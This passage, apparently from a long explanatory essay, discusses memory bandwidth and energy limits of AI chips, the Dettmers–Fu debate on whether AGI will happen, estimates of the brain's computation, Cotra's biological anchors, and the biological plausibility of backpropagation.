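Newer chips read faster. In the same lecture, Pope said that Nvidia's Rubin generation, which came out in 2026, has about 288 GB of HBM and reads about 20 TB/s (Dwarkesh Podcast). At that speed, the model in the example would take 3.5 milliseconds per token, a sixth of the H100's time. But arithmetic has sped up too. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs, measured on 64-bit numbers, rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth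 rose 17-fold. They expect the gap to keep growing. Pope, however, thinks the ratio of arithmetic speed to reading speed has been fairly stable over the last few generations, at around 300 multiplications in the time it takes to read one weight.

### Dettmers's argument that AGI will not happen

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is known for methods that let large models run on fewer bits per weight. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argued that people who expect AGI treat computation as an abstract idea and forget about the machines. His argument has four main premises:

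1. Computation is physical. To do anything useful, a machine has to bring distant pieces of information together and combine them.
2. Moving data is costly. Smaller transistors keep making arithmetic cheaper, but the cost of moving data grows with the square of the distance. A chip designer could easily provide 10¹⁹ FLOP/s on one chip, but no memory could keep it supplied.
3. Chips have little improvement left. GPUs reached their best performance for the price around 2018. Since then the gains have come from features that engineers can add only once, such as HBM and arithmetic with 16, then 8, then 4 bits. Better ways to connect chips in a rack will run out in 2026 or 2027.
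4. Steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. If every doubling of computing power brings the same gain, ten such gains take about 1,000 times as much computing power. While chips kept getting better, developers could pay for this with roughly steady budgets. Without better chips, their costs grow exponentially.

Dettmers concluded that we have "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". He also thinks the transformer is close to the best design physics allows, so a very intelligent AI could not get far by redesigning itself or its chips.

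Dettmers's argument depends partly on his definition of AGI, which requires a machine that can do everything people can, including physical work. He argues that robots will have a limited impact because data from the physical world are expensive to collect, factories already have specialised machines, and many of the remaining tasks, such as folding laundry, are hardly worth automating. These points don't apply if AGI means a machine that can do essentially all intellectual work. Dettmers himself wrote in January 2026 that AI agents should produce more than 90% of code and text, though with people directing them.

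The first two premises are sound, and the 70-billion-weight example illustrates them. The exponent in the second is less certain, since Lee and Bruck cite studies in which the energy needed to move a bit grows with between the first and third power of distance. The third premise is partly right. Bandwidth per chip has risen about sixfold since the H100, a meaningful improvement. But Dettmers was writing about performance for the price, and Ma and Patterson found that HBM became about 35% more expensive between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. Memory prices of all kinds then surged in 2026.

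The fourth premise describes a real pattern, but it would put AGI out of reach only if AGI needed more computing than the remaining resources can provide, and Dettmers does not estimate how much it would need. He compares AI to the human brain, which he thinks could not have grown larger because a pregnant woman could not supply the energy for it. However, a data centre operator who needs more energy can buy it.

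### Fu's reply and what happened in 2026

Dan Fu of the University of California, San Diego, who also leads low-level GPU software at Together AI, replied within days. Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025) summarises his essay. Fu pointed out that leading training runs use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and that the share is often below 10% when models are in use. Better software and 4-bit training could recover some of the rest. He also argued that the models of 2025 were built on older hardware and did not yet reflect clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs.

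Fu's numbers show room to improve, but how much is less clear. Going from 20% to 100% use would make training five times as fast, but nobody reaches 100%. The figures for models in use are low largely because of the memory bottleneck. In the single-user example, the chip uses about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity, and no software could raise that much without more users or more text to process at once. *Inference Arithmetic* compares real systems with a ceiling that takes memory speed into account, and finds that a 70-billion-weight model reaches 20% to 50% of it, so better software could make the model run two to five times as fast.

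Fu's point about the delay between hardware and models is stronger, because it concerns chips that companies had already bought. The two men debated their essays on The MAD Podcast in January 2026 (*The End of GPU Scaling*) and agreed that AI agents were already useful. Fu thought the agents had become good enough to help write GPU software, which is among the hardest kinds of programming.

AI kept improving in 2026. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in November that the length of the software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. This does not refute Dettmers's two-year forecast, since it runs until the end of 2027 and he predicted only an end to gains from scale. He allowed that smaller companies might build the best model through new ideas. But if research can keep AI improving after hardware stops improving, the limit on hardware would not stop AI progress.

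### The same model on two kinds of chip

If the separation of memory and processing limited what a machine could compute, a model should become more capable on a chip that keeps its weights beside the arithmetic units. Cerebras and Groq have built such chips, filling them with on-chip memory to avoid DRAM, and Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer. A model too large for one chip can be divided among several. In 2025 Cerebras announced that it was running a 70-billion-weight version of DeepSeek R1.

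Suppose a GPU and a set of chips with on-chip memory run a model with the same weights, input and rule for choosing tokens. Both do the same multiplications and additions, so they should compute the same probabilities for the next token. The chips with on-chip memory finish sooner because each weight travels a shorter distance to the processing units.

The results can differ slightly because of rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers matters. If it keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference like this can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the text may then diverge. But rounding differences can also occur between two GPUs, or on one GPU when the number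 of users changes. They don't depend on how far the memory is from the processor, and they don't make either version more intelligent.

The separation therefore affects speed and cost, but not what a machine can compute. Keeping memory on the chip has drawbacks too. Ma and Patterson report that LLMs soon outgrew the on-chip memory in Cerebras's and Groq's designs, and that both companies later had to add external DRAM.

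Cerebras and Groq's chips still fetch each weight, though over a very short distance, whereas a synapse stores its strength where it is used. Some engineers go further and build processors into the memory chips. Lee and Bruck, one of whom works for the memory manufacturer SK Hynix, calculate that bringing computation to the data could cut energy use more than 30-fold if moving data takes 1,000 times as much energy as computing. The company UPMEM reported a 20-fold gain for its chips, but tests on real hardware found energy savings of 11% to 20% on some database operations and a 58% increase in energy use on others. Ma and Patterson think this approach suits data-centre LLMs poorly, because programmers would have to cut each model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely need to communicate.

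### When cost becomes a limit on ability

In practice, a system cannot do a task if the computing it needs would take too long or cost too much. For example, a robot that has to correct its balance within 10 milliseconds cannot wait 21 milliseconds for a model to produce a token, so it needs a smaller model or a faster chip.

Long reasoning also takes time. Many LLMs now write out a chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and each token depends on the ones before it, so the chain cannot simply be split across more chips. A million tokens would take almost six hours on the H100 in the example and about an hour on a Rubin. Someone who needs the answer in ten minutes would have to use a shorter chain.

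Price is less of an obstacle at today's model sizes. A person talking at 150 words a minute would need about 83 hours to speak a million tokens. The model in the example writes a million tokens for $12 when one person uses it, or for a few cents when many people share it. Even a model with 10,000 times as many weights would cost about $5 per hour of speech, if enough people shared it and contexts and communication between chips added no cost.

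Training such a model would be much harder to afford. Patel and Singh estimate that training Llama 3 70B took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 20% of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that is 4.4 million chip-hours, or about $9 million at $2 an hour. A model with 10,000 times as many weights would cost about $90 billion to train on the same text. Developers normally increase the amount of text along with the number of weights, and 10,000 times as much text would raise the cost to about $900 trillion, several times what the world economy produces in a year. Dettmers's fourth premise would stop progress in this way if AGI required a vastly larger model and nobody found a more efficient way to train one.

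### Energy per operation in brains and chips

The brain appears to do a great deal with very little energy, and people often credit this to its having memory and processing in the same place. If 100 trillion synapses each receive about four spikes a second, the brain handles 4 × 10¹⁴ synaptic signals a second. It runs on 20 watts, so each signal uses roughly 0.05 pJ. At each signal, the synapse in effect multiplies the spike by its own strength and the receiving cell adds up the results, so one signal is loosely comparable to one multiplication and addition on a chip.

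| System | Energy per operation |
|---|---|
| Brain, per synaptic signal | about 0.05 pJ |
| Arithmetic unit of a 7-nanometre chip, on its own | 0.1 pJ |
| Whole H100 at 700 watts, with its arithmetic units fully busy | about 0.7 pJ |
| Whole H100 at 700 watts, with one user | about 200 pJ |

By this measure, arithmetic on a chip takes about as much energy as a synaptic signal. Most of the brain's advantage comes from not having to fetch its weights, and a chip recovers much of that advantage when it serves enough users at once. *More than MACs* extrapolates from current trends that a digital multiplication could match or beat a synaptic operation's efficiency within about a decade. It also concludes that GPUs serving many users can approach or exceed the brain's efficiency per token. In the example with 300 users, the H100 uses about 0.05 joules per token. A person's brain uses about 6 joules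 in the time it takes to say a token, though it also sees, hears and controls the body, and may put much more thought into each word.

The brain's figure is very uncertain. Part of its energy goes to upkeep rather than signalling, many spikes release no chemicals at the synapse, and a synapse may do more work than a single multiplication. Lee and Bruck assume 10¹⁸ operations a second, which gives 0.00002 pJ per operation and makes the brain about 2,500 times as efficient as in the table. They take that rate from a popular article, and estimates of how much the brain computes vary widely.

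### Whether the brain is near the physical limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is absolute temperature. At body temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The estimate of 0.05 pJ per synaptic signal is about 17 million times as much. Using a different count, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that the brain's computation was about half a million times less efficient than the limit. He concluded that machines could in principle be far more efficient than brains.

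Jacob Cannell, an AI engineer, disagreed in a 2022 essay. Landauer's minimum applies to a single erasure, and a device working that close to it would make constant errors. Cannell argued that reliable operation takes much more energy and that one synaptic signal is equivalent to many single-bit operations. He also argued that brains and chips use most of their energy sending signals along wires. By his accounting, the brain is nearly as efficient at its task as any practical device could be, and chips are running out of room to improve.

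The dispute is largely about the energy needed to send data along wires. Steven Byrnes and others replied that Cannell had mistaken a feature of present technology for a law of nature. Lee and Bruck give the standard formula for the energy needed to send a bit along a wire, ½CV², where C is the wire's capacitance and V is the voltage. Longer wires have more capacitance and so need more energy. But halving the voltage cuts the energy to a quarter, and the voltage on today's chips depends mostly on what transistors need to switch reliably. Optical fibre carries signals much further for the same energy. Landauer's limit doesn't support Cannell's argument, because it applies to erasing information rather than moving it.

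Byrnes's objection seems right about what physics allows, but Cannell may still be right about the chips that companies can build in the next decade or so. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 76 billion transistors, draws 450 watts and runs at about 2.2 billion cycles a second. If half its transistors switched in every cycle, each switch would use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. This is nearly 2,000 times Landauer's minimum but only a few times what engineers expect from the last generations of conventional transistors. Fewer transistors probably switch in each cycle, which would mean that each switch uses more energy and that there is somewhat more room for improvement.

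Data movement has more room for improvement. The memory that *RPU* proposes would use 1.45 pJ per bit, 2.4 times less than HBM3e. Ma and Patterson estimate that putting processors into the base of an HBM stack would cut the power needed to move data by a factor of two to three, and that wider connections between stacked memory and processors could save more. Neuromorphic chips are another option. None of these needs new physics, but stacked chips are hard to cool, and software has to change to suit each design.

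Cannell used his argument against the idea that AI would suddenly become vastly more efficient than the brain, which matters for how fast a takeoff could be. He did not use it to rule out AGI. A machine can match a brain without matching its efficiency. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. Even if its chips needed 1,000 times as much energy as a brain for the same work, it could do the work of 5,000 brains.

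## How much computation a brain performs

Saying that a data centre could do the work of 5,000 brains requires a rough estimate of how much work one brain does. Researchers estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to perform the same tasks as a brain, given the right software. Nobody can measure the brain's own work in FLOP/s, because a brain does not do arithmetic on strings of digits.

The most detailed estimate is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

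These are estimates of what would be enough, and the minimum could be much lower. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when only one other exists. If that bridge has 100,000 bricks, we know that 100,000 are enough, but not whether a better design could use half as many.

### Counting signals at synapses

Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computing needed to model the brain's signals:

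1. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. On average, between 0.1 and 1 spikes arrive at each synapse per second. This makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second.
3. Modelling the effect of each signal takes between 1 and 100 FLOP.
4. The total is therefore between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

For example, 10¹⁴ synapses, one spike a second and 10 FLOP per signal give 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith's firing rates are lower than the four spikes a second used in the earlier estimate of energy per synaptic signal. He gives most weight to a 2003 study by Peter Lennie, who calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. If Carlsmith's rates are right, a 20-watt brain with 10¹⁴ synapses uses 0.2 to 2 picojoules per signal instead of 0.05, which makes it less efficient than the earlier estimate suggested.

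The low figure of 1 FLOP per signal assumes that a spike simply adds the synapse's strength to the voltage of the receiving cell. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough for this, because most of the estimates he collected put the resolution of a synapse at under 5 bits. The high figure of 100 FLOP covers the rise and fall of a signal's effect over about 20 milliseconds, which one engineer estimated at 40 FLOP, plus a margin for things nobody understands yet.

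Simulating a brain also requires computing when each neuron fires. The simplest standard models of a neuron take 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per cell, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 100 billion cells. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of different ions through the cell's membrane, takes about a million FLOP/s per cell, or about 10¹⁷ for the brain. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that the same range also covers learning, and that glial cells and slower chemical signals would add little.

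### Assumptions that change the answer

Several of the inputs are uncertain by a factor of ten or more, and the factors multiply.

| Assumption | Lower choice | Higher choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 10 times |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 | 10 times |
| FLOP per signal | 1 | 100 | 100 times |
| When the computer updates a synapse | Only when a spike arrives | Every millisecond | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

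The largest dispute is about dendrites. In the simple model, a neuron adds up its inputs regardless of where they arrive. Real dendrites can respond more strongly to inputs that arrive close together in time and place, so a single branch may do some processing before its signal reaches the rest of the cell.

How much this adds depends on how faithfully a model must copy it. Among the studies Carlsmith reviewed, David Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. They found that seven layers were enough to copy it closely. The more demanding networks of this general type take between 10⁷ and 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per cell. If every neuron needed one, the brain would require 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. But Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted the voltage of another detailed neuron model with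 over 90% accuracy by adding up its inputs and applying a single nonlinear function. The two groups modelled different cells with different inputs, so the results don't conflict, but Ujfalussy's suggests that a model that needs much less computation may capture most of what a neuron does.

An estimate of the brain's computation can include dendrites without being enormous. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per signal for dendrites and reached 10¹⁹ calculations a second, but he also assumed that each synapse could be active 200 times a second. With Carlsmith's firing rates, the same allowance gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷.

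Simulating chemistry takes far more computation. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating a brain would take anywhere from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for a model of groups of neurons, to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, for a model of the random behaviour of single molecules. Participants at a workshop on brain emulation mostly expected the necessary level of detail to require between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

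Neuroscientists don't yet know who is right. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm in a wide range of situations. With so little data, the conclusions of the experts he consulted depend largely on their starting assumptions. Some start from simple models and ask for evidence that more detail matters, while others start from the biology and ask for evidence that anything can be left out.

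### Two checks on the total

Another way to estimate the brain's computation is to take a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, estimate the computation that job needs, and scale up to the whole brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's processing takes about 10⁹ calculations a second. He treated the brain as about 100,000 times larger than the retina and got 10¹⁴. Eric Drexler compared the brain with neural networks for recognising images, transcribing speech and translating text, and concluded in 2019 that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was enough to match the brain.

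Carlsmith gives this method less weight. The retina mostly passes signals in one direction and may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. Nobody knows everything the visual cortex does, so a network that labels photographs may perform only some of the cortex's functions. He takes the results for the visual cortex as weak evidence that his main range is not much too low.

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, which limits a brain running on 20 watts to at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Sandberg calculates 1.6 × 10²² because he uses a lower minimum energy. A FLOP on an ordinary chip involves many bits, so the limit in FLOP/s should be lower. Carlsmith finds arguments of this kind persuasive but not conclusive. Physical processes can in principle compute without erasing anything, and a computer might need many FLOPs to imitate something that a cell's chemistry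 does in one step.

He also mentions a method based on how much information the brain's connections carry, but he did not check it. The research group AI Impacts used it to estimate between 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

### From a gaming computer to 12 million of them

In a 2015 blog post, ten years before his essay on why AGI will not happen, Tim Dettmers estimated that the brain performs about 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is close to the physical ceiling. He compared a single neuron to a network with several layers and counted computations in dendrites and other parts of the cell.

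Steven Byrnes's estimate is near the other end of the range. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that one gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 could run an AGI at human speed. The AGI had to do science as well as John von Neumann, but Byrnes allowed about three years of work on efficiency after people had learned how to build such a system.

An RTX 4090 performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Matching Dettmers's figure would take 12 million of them, drawing more than 5 gigawatts.

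Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's method and chooses the lower numbers. He thinks 10¹⁴ synapses is a much better guess than 10¹⁵, and 0.1 spikes a second better than 1. He also allows one FLOP per signal, because he thinks much of what dendrites do amounts to simple logical operations. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

Byrnes would then cut the figure by perhaps another factor of 100, because engineers would not have to simulate neurons at all. A laptop can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. Byrnes gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. Reproducing it perfectly required a 3,000-megahertz computer, although imperfect versions had run the same games on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s.

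This is also the best reason to doubt that Dettmers's figure measures how much computing AGI needs. If the brain did the equivalent of 10²¹ FLOP/s, each FLOP could use only about seven times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. By the earlier estimate, each synaptic signal uses millions of times that minimum. A figure as high as 10²¹ makes more sense as an estimate of the computing needed to simulate cells in detail.

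Byrnes's own figure depends on someone finding an efficient algorithm. He says he gives no justification for the factor of 100, though he does not need it to reach 10¹⁴. His main doubt is that researchers may miss some principle that the brain uses and make up for it with far more computing. When he wrote, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that AGI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, much more than he expected.

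### How much a brain has learned

Memory may be a tighter constraint than arithmetic. An H100 performs 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, twice Carlsmith's best guess for a brain. But software that needed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses would take up 100 terabytes of memory, equal to the combined HBM of 1,250 H100s.

Byrnes thinks it would need far less. He estimated in 2023 that an adult brain holds at most about 10 GB of learned information, or one bit for every 1,000 synapses. He reasoned that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores the sort of knowledge found in an LLM, such as vocabulary and facts about celebrities. From the size of LLMs, he guessed that this part holds about 10¹⁰ bits, which implies 10¹¹ bits, or a little over 10 GB, for the whole cortex. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with about 10 GB.

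The synapses could outnumber the bits so heavily because synapses perform calculations as well as store information. If a brain uses the same fact in 1,000 calculations, it may need 1,000 synapses to do so. For instance, the visual cortex probably learns to detect edges separately for each small patch of the visual field, whereas a convolutional network learns this once and applies the same weights across the whole image.

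In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 GB after a commenter reminded him of Kim Peek, an American who was said to know at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Those books alone might take up 3 GB after compression.

The change matters more for the gaming computer than Byrnes suggests. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory and reads about 1,000 GB a second. It could read through 10 GB of knowledge 100 times a second, but 100 GB would not fit in its memory. Byrnes kept his 75% figure anyway. He had already argued that a brain uses only a small part of its knowledge at any moment, which is why people sometimes need a hint to recall something they know. If AGI software worked the same way, it could keep most of its knowledge in slower memory.

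Jacob Cannell, who had argued that brains are close to the practical limit of efficiency, thought that training an AGI would take about 1,000 GPUs because of the memory required. As Byrnes understood him, compressing the brain's knowledge so heavily would also greatly increase the computation needed to use it. Byrnes was not convinced, but he lowered his probabilities a little.

### A lifetime of computing

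Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s a brain does the equivalent of about 10²⁴ FLOP by age 30. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, and Dettmers's estimate gives 10³⁰.

AI companies rarely publish how much computing they use to train a model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10²⁶ FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that the total includes reinforcement learning and that many of the models "used considerably less". A reply there points out that Kaplan wrote only "most", so Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

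If Carlsmith's best guess is right, these models used up to 100 times as much computation as a person's brain performs by age 30. If the top of his range is right, they used no more than the brain does. If Dettmers is right, they used less than a ten-thousandth as much as the brain.

Matching a lifetime's computation is not enough for AGI. Llama 3 70B passed the 10²⁴ mark in 2024, with 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, but could not do most people's jobs. The comparison leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain's wiring and learning rules over hundreds of millions of years before any individual started to learn. An engineer has to find equivalents through insight or many experiments, and the computation for a single training run does not include that work. LLMs have a different head start because they learn from text that records what billions of people worked out.

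Brains and AI systems also divide their computation differently between learning and work. A person's brain does about 20 times as much computation in becoming a competent 20-year-old engineer as in one year of engineering work. For AI, Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, estimated the corresponding ratio at several hundred million. Byrnes, who compares the two ratios, has no good explanation for the difference. If an AGI could learn with as little computation as a person does, the hardware that ran it could also train it.

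### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used his estimate in a 2020 forecast of when companies could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She assumed such a system would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run, ten times Carlsmith's best guess. She then used several methods, which she called biological anchors, to estimate how much computation its training would need, and gave each a weight.

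| Anchor | What sets the amount of training | Rough FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes while growing up | 10²⁴, before adjustments | 5% |
| Neural network (three versions) | What current methods would need for a network of the brain's size | 10³⁰ to 10³⁶ | 65% |
| Genome | A network with about as many weights as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems computed since they first appeared | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

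She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that none of them was enough.

The neural-network range is so wide because nobody knew how long a task has to last before the system gets feedback on its performance. Suppose training takes 10¹⁴ examples and the system runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10¹⁶ × 10¹⁴ = 10³⁰ FLOP. If each lasts a million seconds (about 12 days), as a real project might, training takes 10³⁶ FLOP.

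To turn these amounts into dates, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and spending to keep doubling every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. She therefore estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050.

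### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in 2021 with an essay that called forecasts of this type a trick that never works. He argued that AGI will arrive when someone finds an algorithm that works on the computers available. How much computation it needs will depend on the algorithm, and evolution's design is a poor guide to the amount. AGI might need far more or far less computation than a brain, depending on how efficient the algorithm is, so an estimate of the brain's computation cannot be used to predict when AGI will arrive. Moravec had used such an estimate in 1988 to forecast human-level machines by about 2010. Cotra's median forecast was 30 years away, and Yudkowsky noted an old joke that AI is always 30 years away.

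Yudkowsky takes an extreme view of how far algorithms could improve. In a discussion quoted by Byrnes, he said that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Byrnes doubts it, because a 286 can use only 16 megabytes of memory. But weaker versions of that claim have good support. For example, chess programs beat every human using networks of under 50 million weights, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses.

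Karnofsky answered that the forecast was more useful for setting bounds than for picking a year. If companies will probably be able to afford even a wasteful method by some date, a better algorithm can only make AGI arrive sooner, so Yudkowsky's objection is mostly a reason to expect it earlier. This is an argument against very late dates if some known method would succeed with enough computation, which nobody has shown. It doesn't rule out AGI arriving earlier than expected.

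### The forecast in 2026

Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022, and many current forecasts are much earlier. Her forecast was wrong mainly because she underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. She assumed that the computation needed would halve every two to three years, which makes training 4 to 8 times as efficient over six years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated a gain of about sixfold every year, which would compound to almost 50,000 times over the same period. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would be equivalent to about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, enough to reach the bottom of her neural-network range. The estimate is uncertain, and the rate may not have held for all six years.

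Spending on single runs explains less of the difference. At the H100 prices and usage assumed earlier, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, well under the $1 billion she expected for the largest run of 2025. Other companies may have spent more.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, also thinks training computation is a poor guide to how fast frontier AI advances, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that regulations for large developers apply from 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, because some highly capable models fall below the higher threshold.

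Yudkowsky was right that the algorithm matters more than the brain's FLOP count. But finding better algorithms also takes computing power, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to better algorithms, and lists computing power for experiments as one of the things that produce them. A company with more chips can try more algorithms, even if the one that works needs very few chips.

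## Whether artificial networks learn and represent the world as brains do

If the algorithm matters more than the amount of computing, a comparison of AI with the brain has to cover how each learns. Nearly all of today's artificial networks learn by backpropagation, but most neuroscientists doubt that the brain uses it, at least in its standard form. Yet activity inside trained networks partly resembles activity in the brain.

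### How backpropagation divides up the blame

An example network has one input, two hidden units called A and B, and one output. The weights from the input are 1 to A and 2 to B. The weights to the output are 3 from A and −1 from B. The input is 1, and the output should be 2.

1. The computer runs the network forward. A produces 1 and B produces 2, so the output is 3 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 1.
2. It subtracts the target from the output, which gives an error of −1.
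3. For each weight into the output, it multiplies the error by the activity that came through that connection. This gives −1 for A's connection and −2 for B's.
4. To find how much each hidden unit contributed, it multiplies the error by the unit's weight to the output. This gives −3 for A and +1 for B.
5. For each weight from the input, it multiplies the hidden unit's result by the input, which here is 1.
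6. It moves every weight a small step in the direction opposite to its share of the blame. Here the step is 5% of the blame.

| Connection | Weight before | Blame | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to A | 1 | −3 | 1.15 |
| Input to B | 2 | +1 | 1.95 |
| A to output | 3 | −1 | 3.05 |
| B to output | −1 | −2 | −0.9 |

With the new weights, the output is about 1.75, much closer to 2. The "blame" is the gradient, the rate at which the error measure (here half the squared error) changes as the weight changes. In a deeper network, the computer repeats step 4 for each layer, working backwards from the output, and also multiplies by the slope of each unit's function. For ReLU, that slope is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it isn't.

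Backpropagation is efficient because one backward pass computes how much each weight contributed to the error. Testing the weights by changing one at a time would take 70 billion runs for a model with 70 billion weights.

### Why a brain seems unable to do the same

*The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, calls backpropagation "famously biologically implausible". One reason is that in step 4, the computer needs the number 3, the strength of the connection from A to the output, to adjust the connection from the input to A. Synapses generally carry signals one way, so a brain would need a second connection of the same strength from the output back to A, and would have to keep the two equal as learning changed them. The cortex has many feedback connections, but nobody has found a process that matches them to the forward ones so exactly. Researchers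 call this the weight transport problem.

Timing is another difficulty. Backpropagation has a forward phase and a backward phase, and the computer stores each unit's activity from the forward phase until the error signal reaches that unit. Animals keep seeing and acting while they learn. If a neuron used the same spikes to carry both its response to input and its error signal, the cells receiving them would need some way to distinguish the two.

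A synapse also lacks the information it would need. It can respond to activity in the two cells it joins and to chemicals around it, but its contribution to the error depends on what the whole network produced. Dopamine could broadcast a general signal that things went better or worse than expected. But in the example, a signal to every synapse that the output was too low would not be enough, because the weight into A has to go up and the weight into B has to go down.

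The cortex may have ways to make such a broadcast more selective. Etter describes a circuit in which one type of inhibitory cell normally blocks signals in the outer dendrites of the cortex's main neurons. When a signal about reward or attention arrives, a second type of inhibitory cell inhibits the first, and synapses on those dendrites can then change. Getting such circuits to work in deep artificial networks is still an open problem.

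Raugel, Seitzer and Szafraniec (2026), in *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, looked for signs of backpropagation in the human brain. They tested whether gradients from artificial vision networks could predict brain activity recorded while people looked at photographs, using functional MRI to show where the activity occurred and magnetoencephalography to show when. The gradients did predict brain signals, mainly in higher visual areas and at later moments. But backpropagation computes gradients for the last layer first and works back to the earliest, and neither the timing nor the location of the brain signals followed that pattern. This is evidence against a literal version of backpropagation in the brain, but weaker evidence against approximate versions, because the gradients came from the networks' training goals and the brain may be learning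 something else.

### Substitutes that change the feedback

In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues proposed feedback alignment, a simple answer to the weight transport problem. The error travels back through separate connections with fixed, random strengths. Suppose these strengths are 1 for A and 2 for B, instead of the correct 3 and −1. The blame is then −1 for A and −2 for B, so B's incoming weight moves the wrong way. The output still improves, from 1 to about 1.31, because the change to A outweighs the mistake with B. In general, a small enough step reduces the error if its direction is less than 90 degrees from the correct one. As training continues, the forward weights tend to align with the random feedback, which makes the feedback more useful.

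Feedback alignment works well on small problems but not on large ones. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested it on the ImageNet photographs. A network trained with feedback alignment labelled about 7% of new pictures correctly, while the same network trained with backpropagation labelled about 29%. Target propagation, in which the feedback gives each layer a target for its activity rather than a measure of its error, did even worse. Etter reports that later versions come increasingly close to backpropagation at classifying images.

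Networks can approach backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet even if their backward connections only have the same signs as the forward ones, according to Etter. In 2019 Mohamed Akrout and colleagues described two ways for a network to learn suitable feedback strengths from its own activity, and both nearly matched backpropagation on ImageNet. So weight transport no longer looks like a decisive objection, because the brain could have learned approximate feedback. This would not explain how the brain keeps error signals separate from ordinary ones.

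### Substitutes that change the activity first

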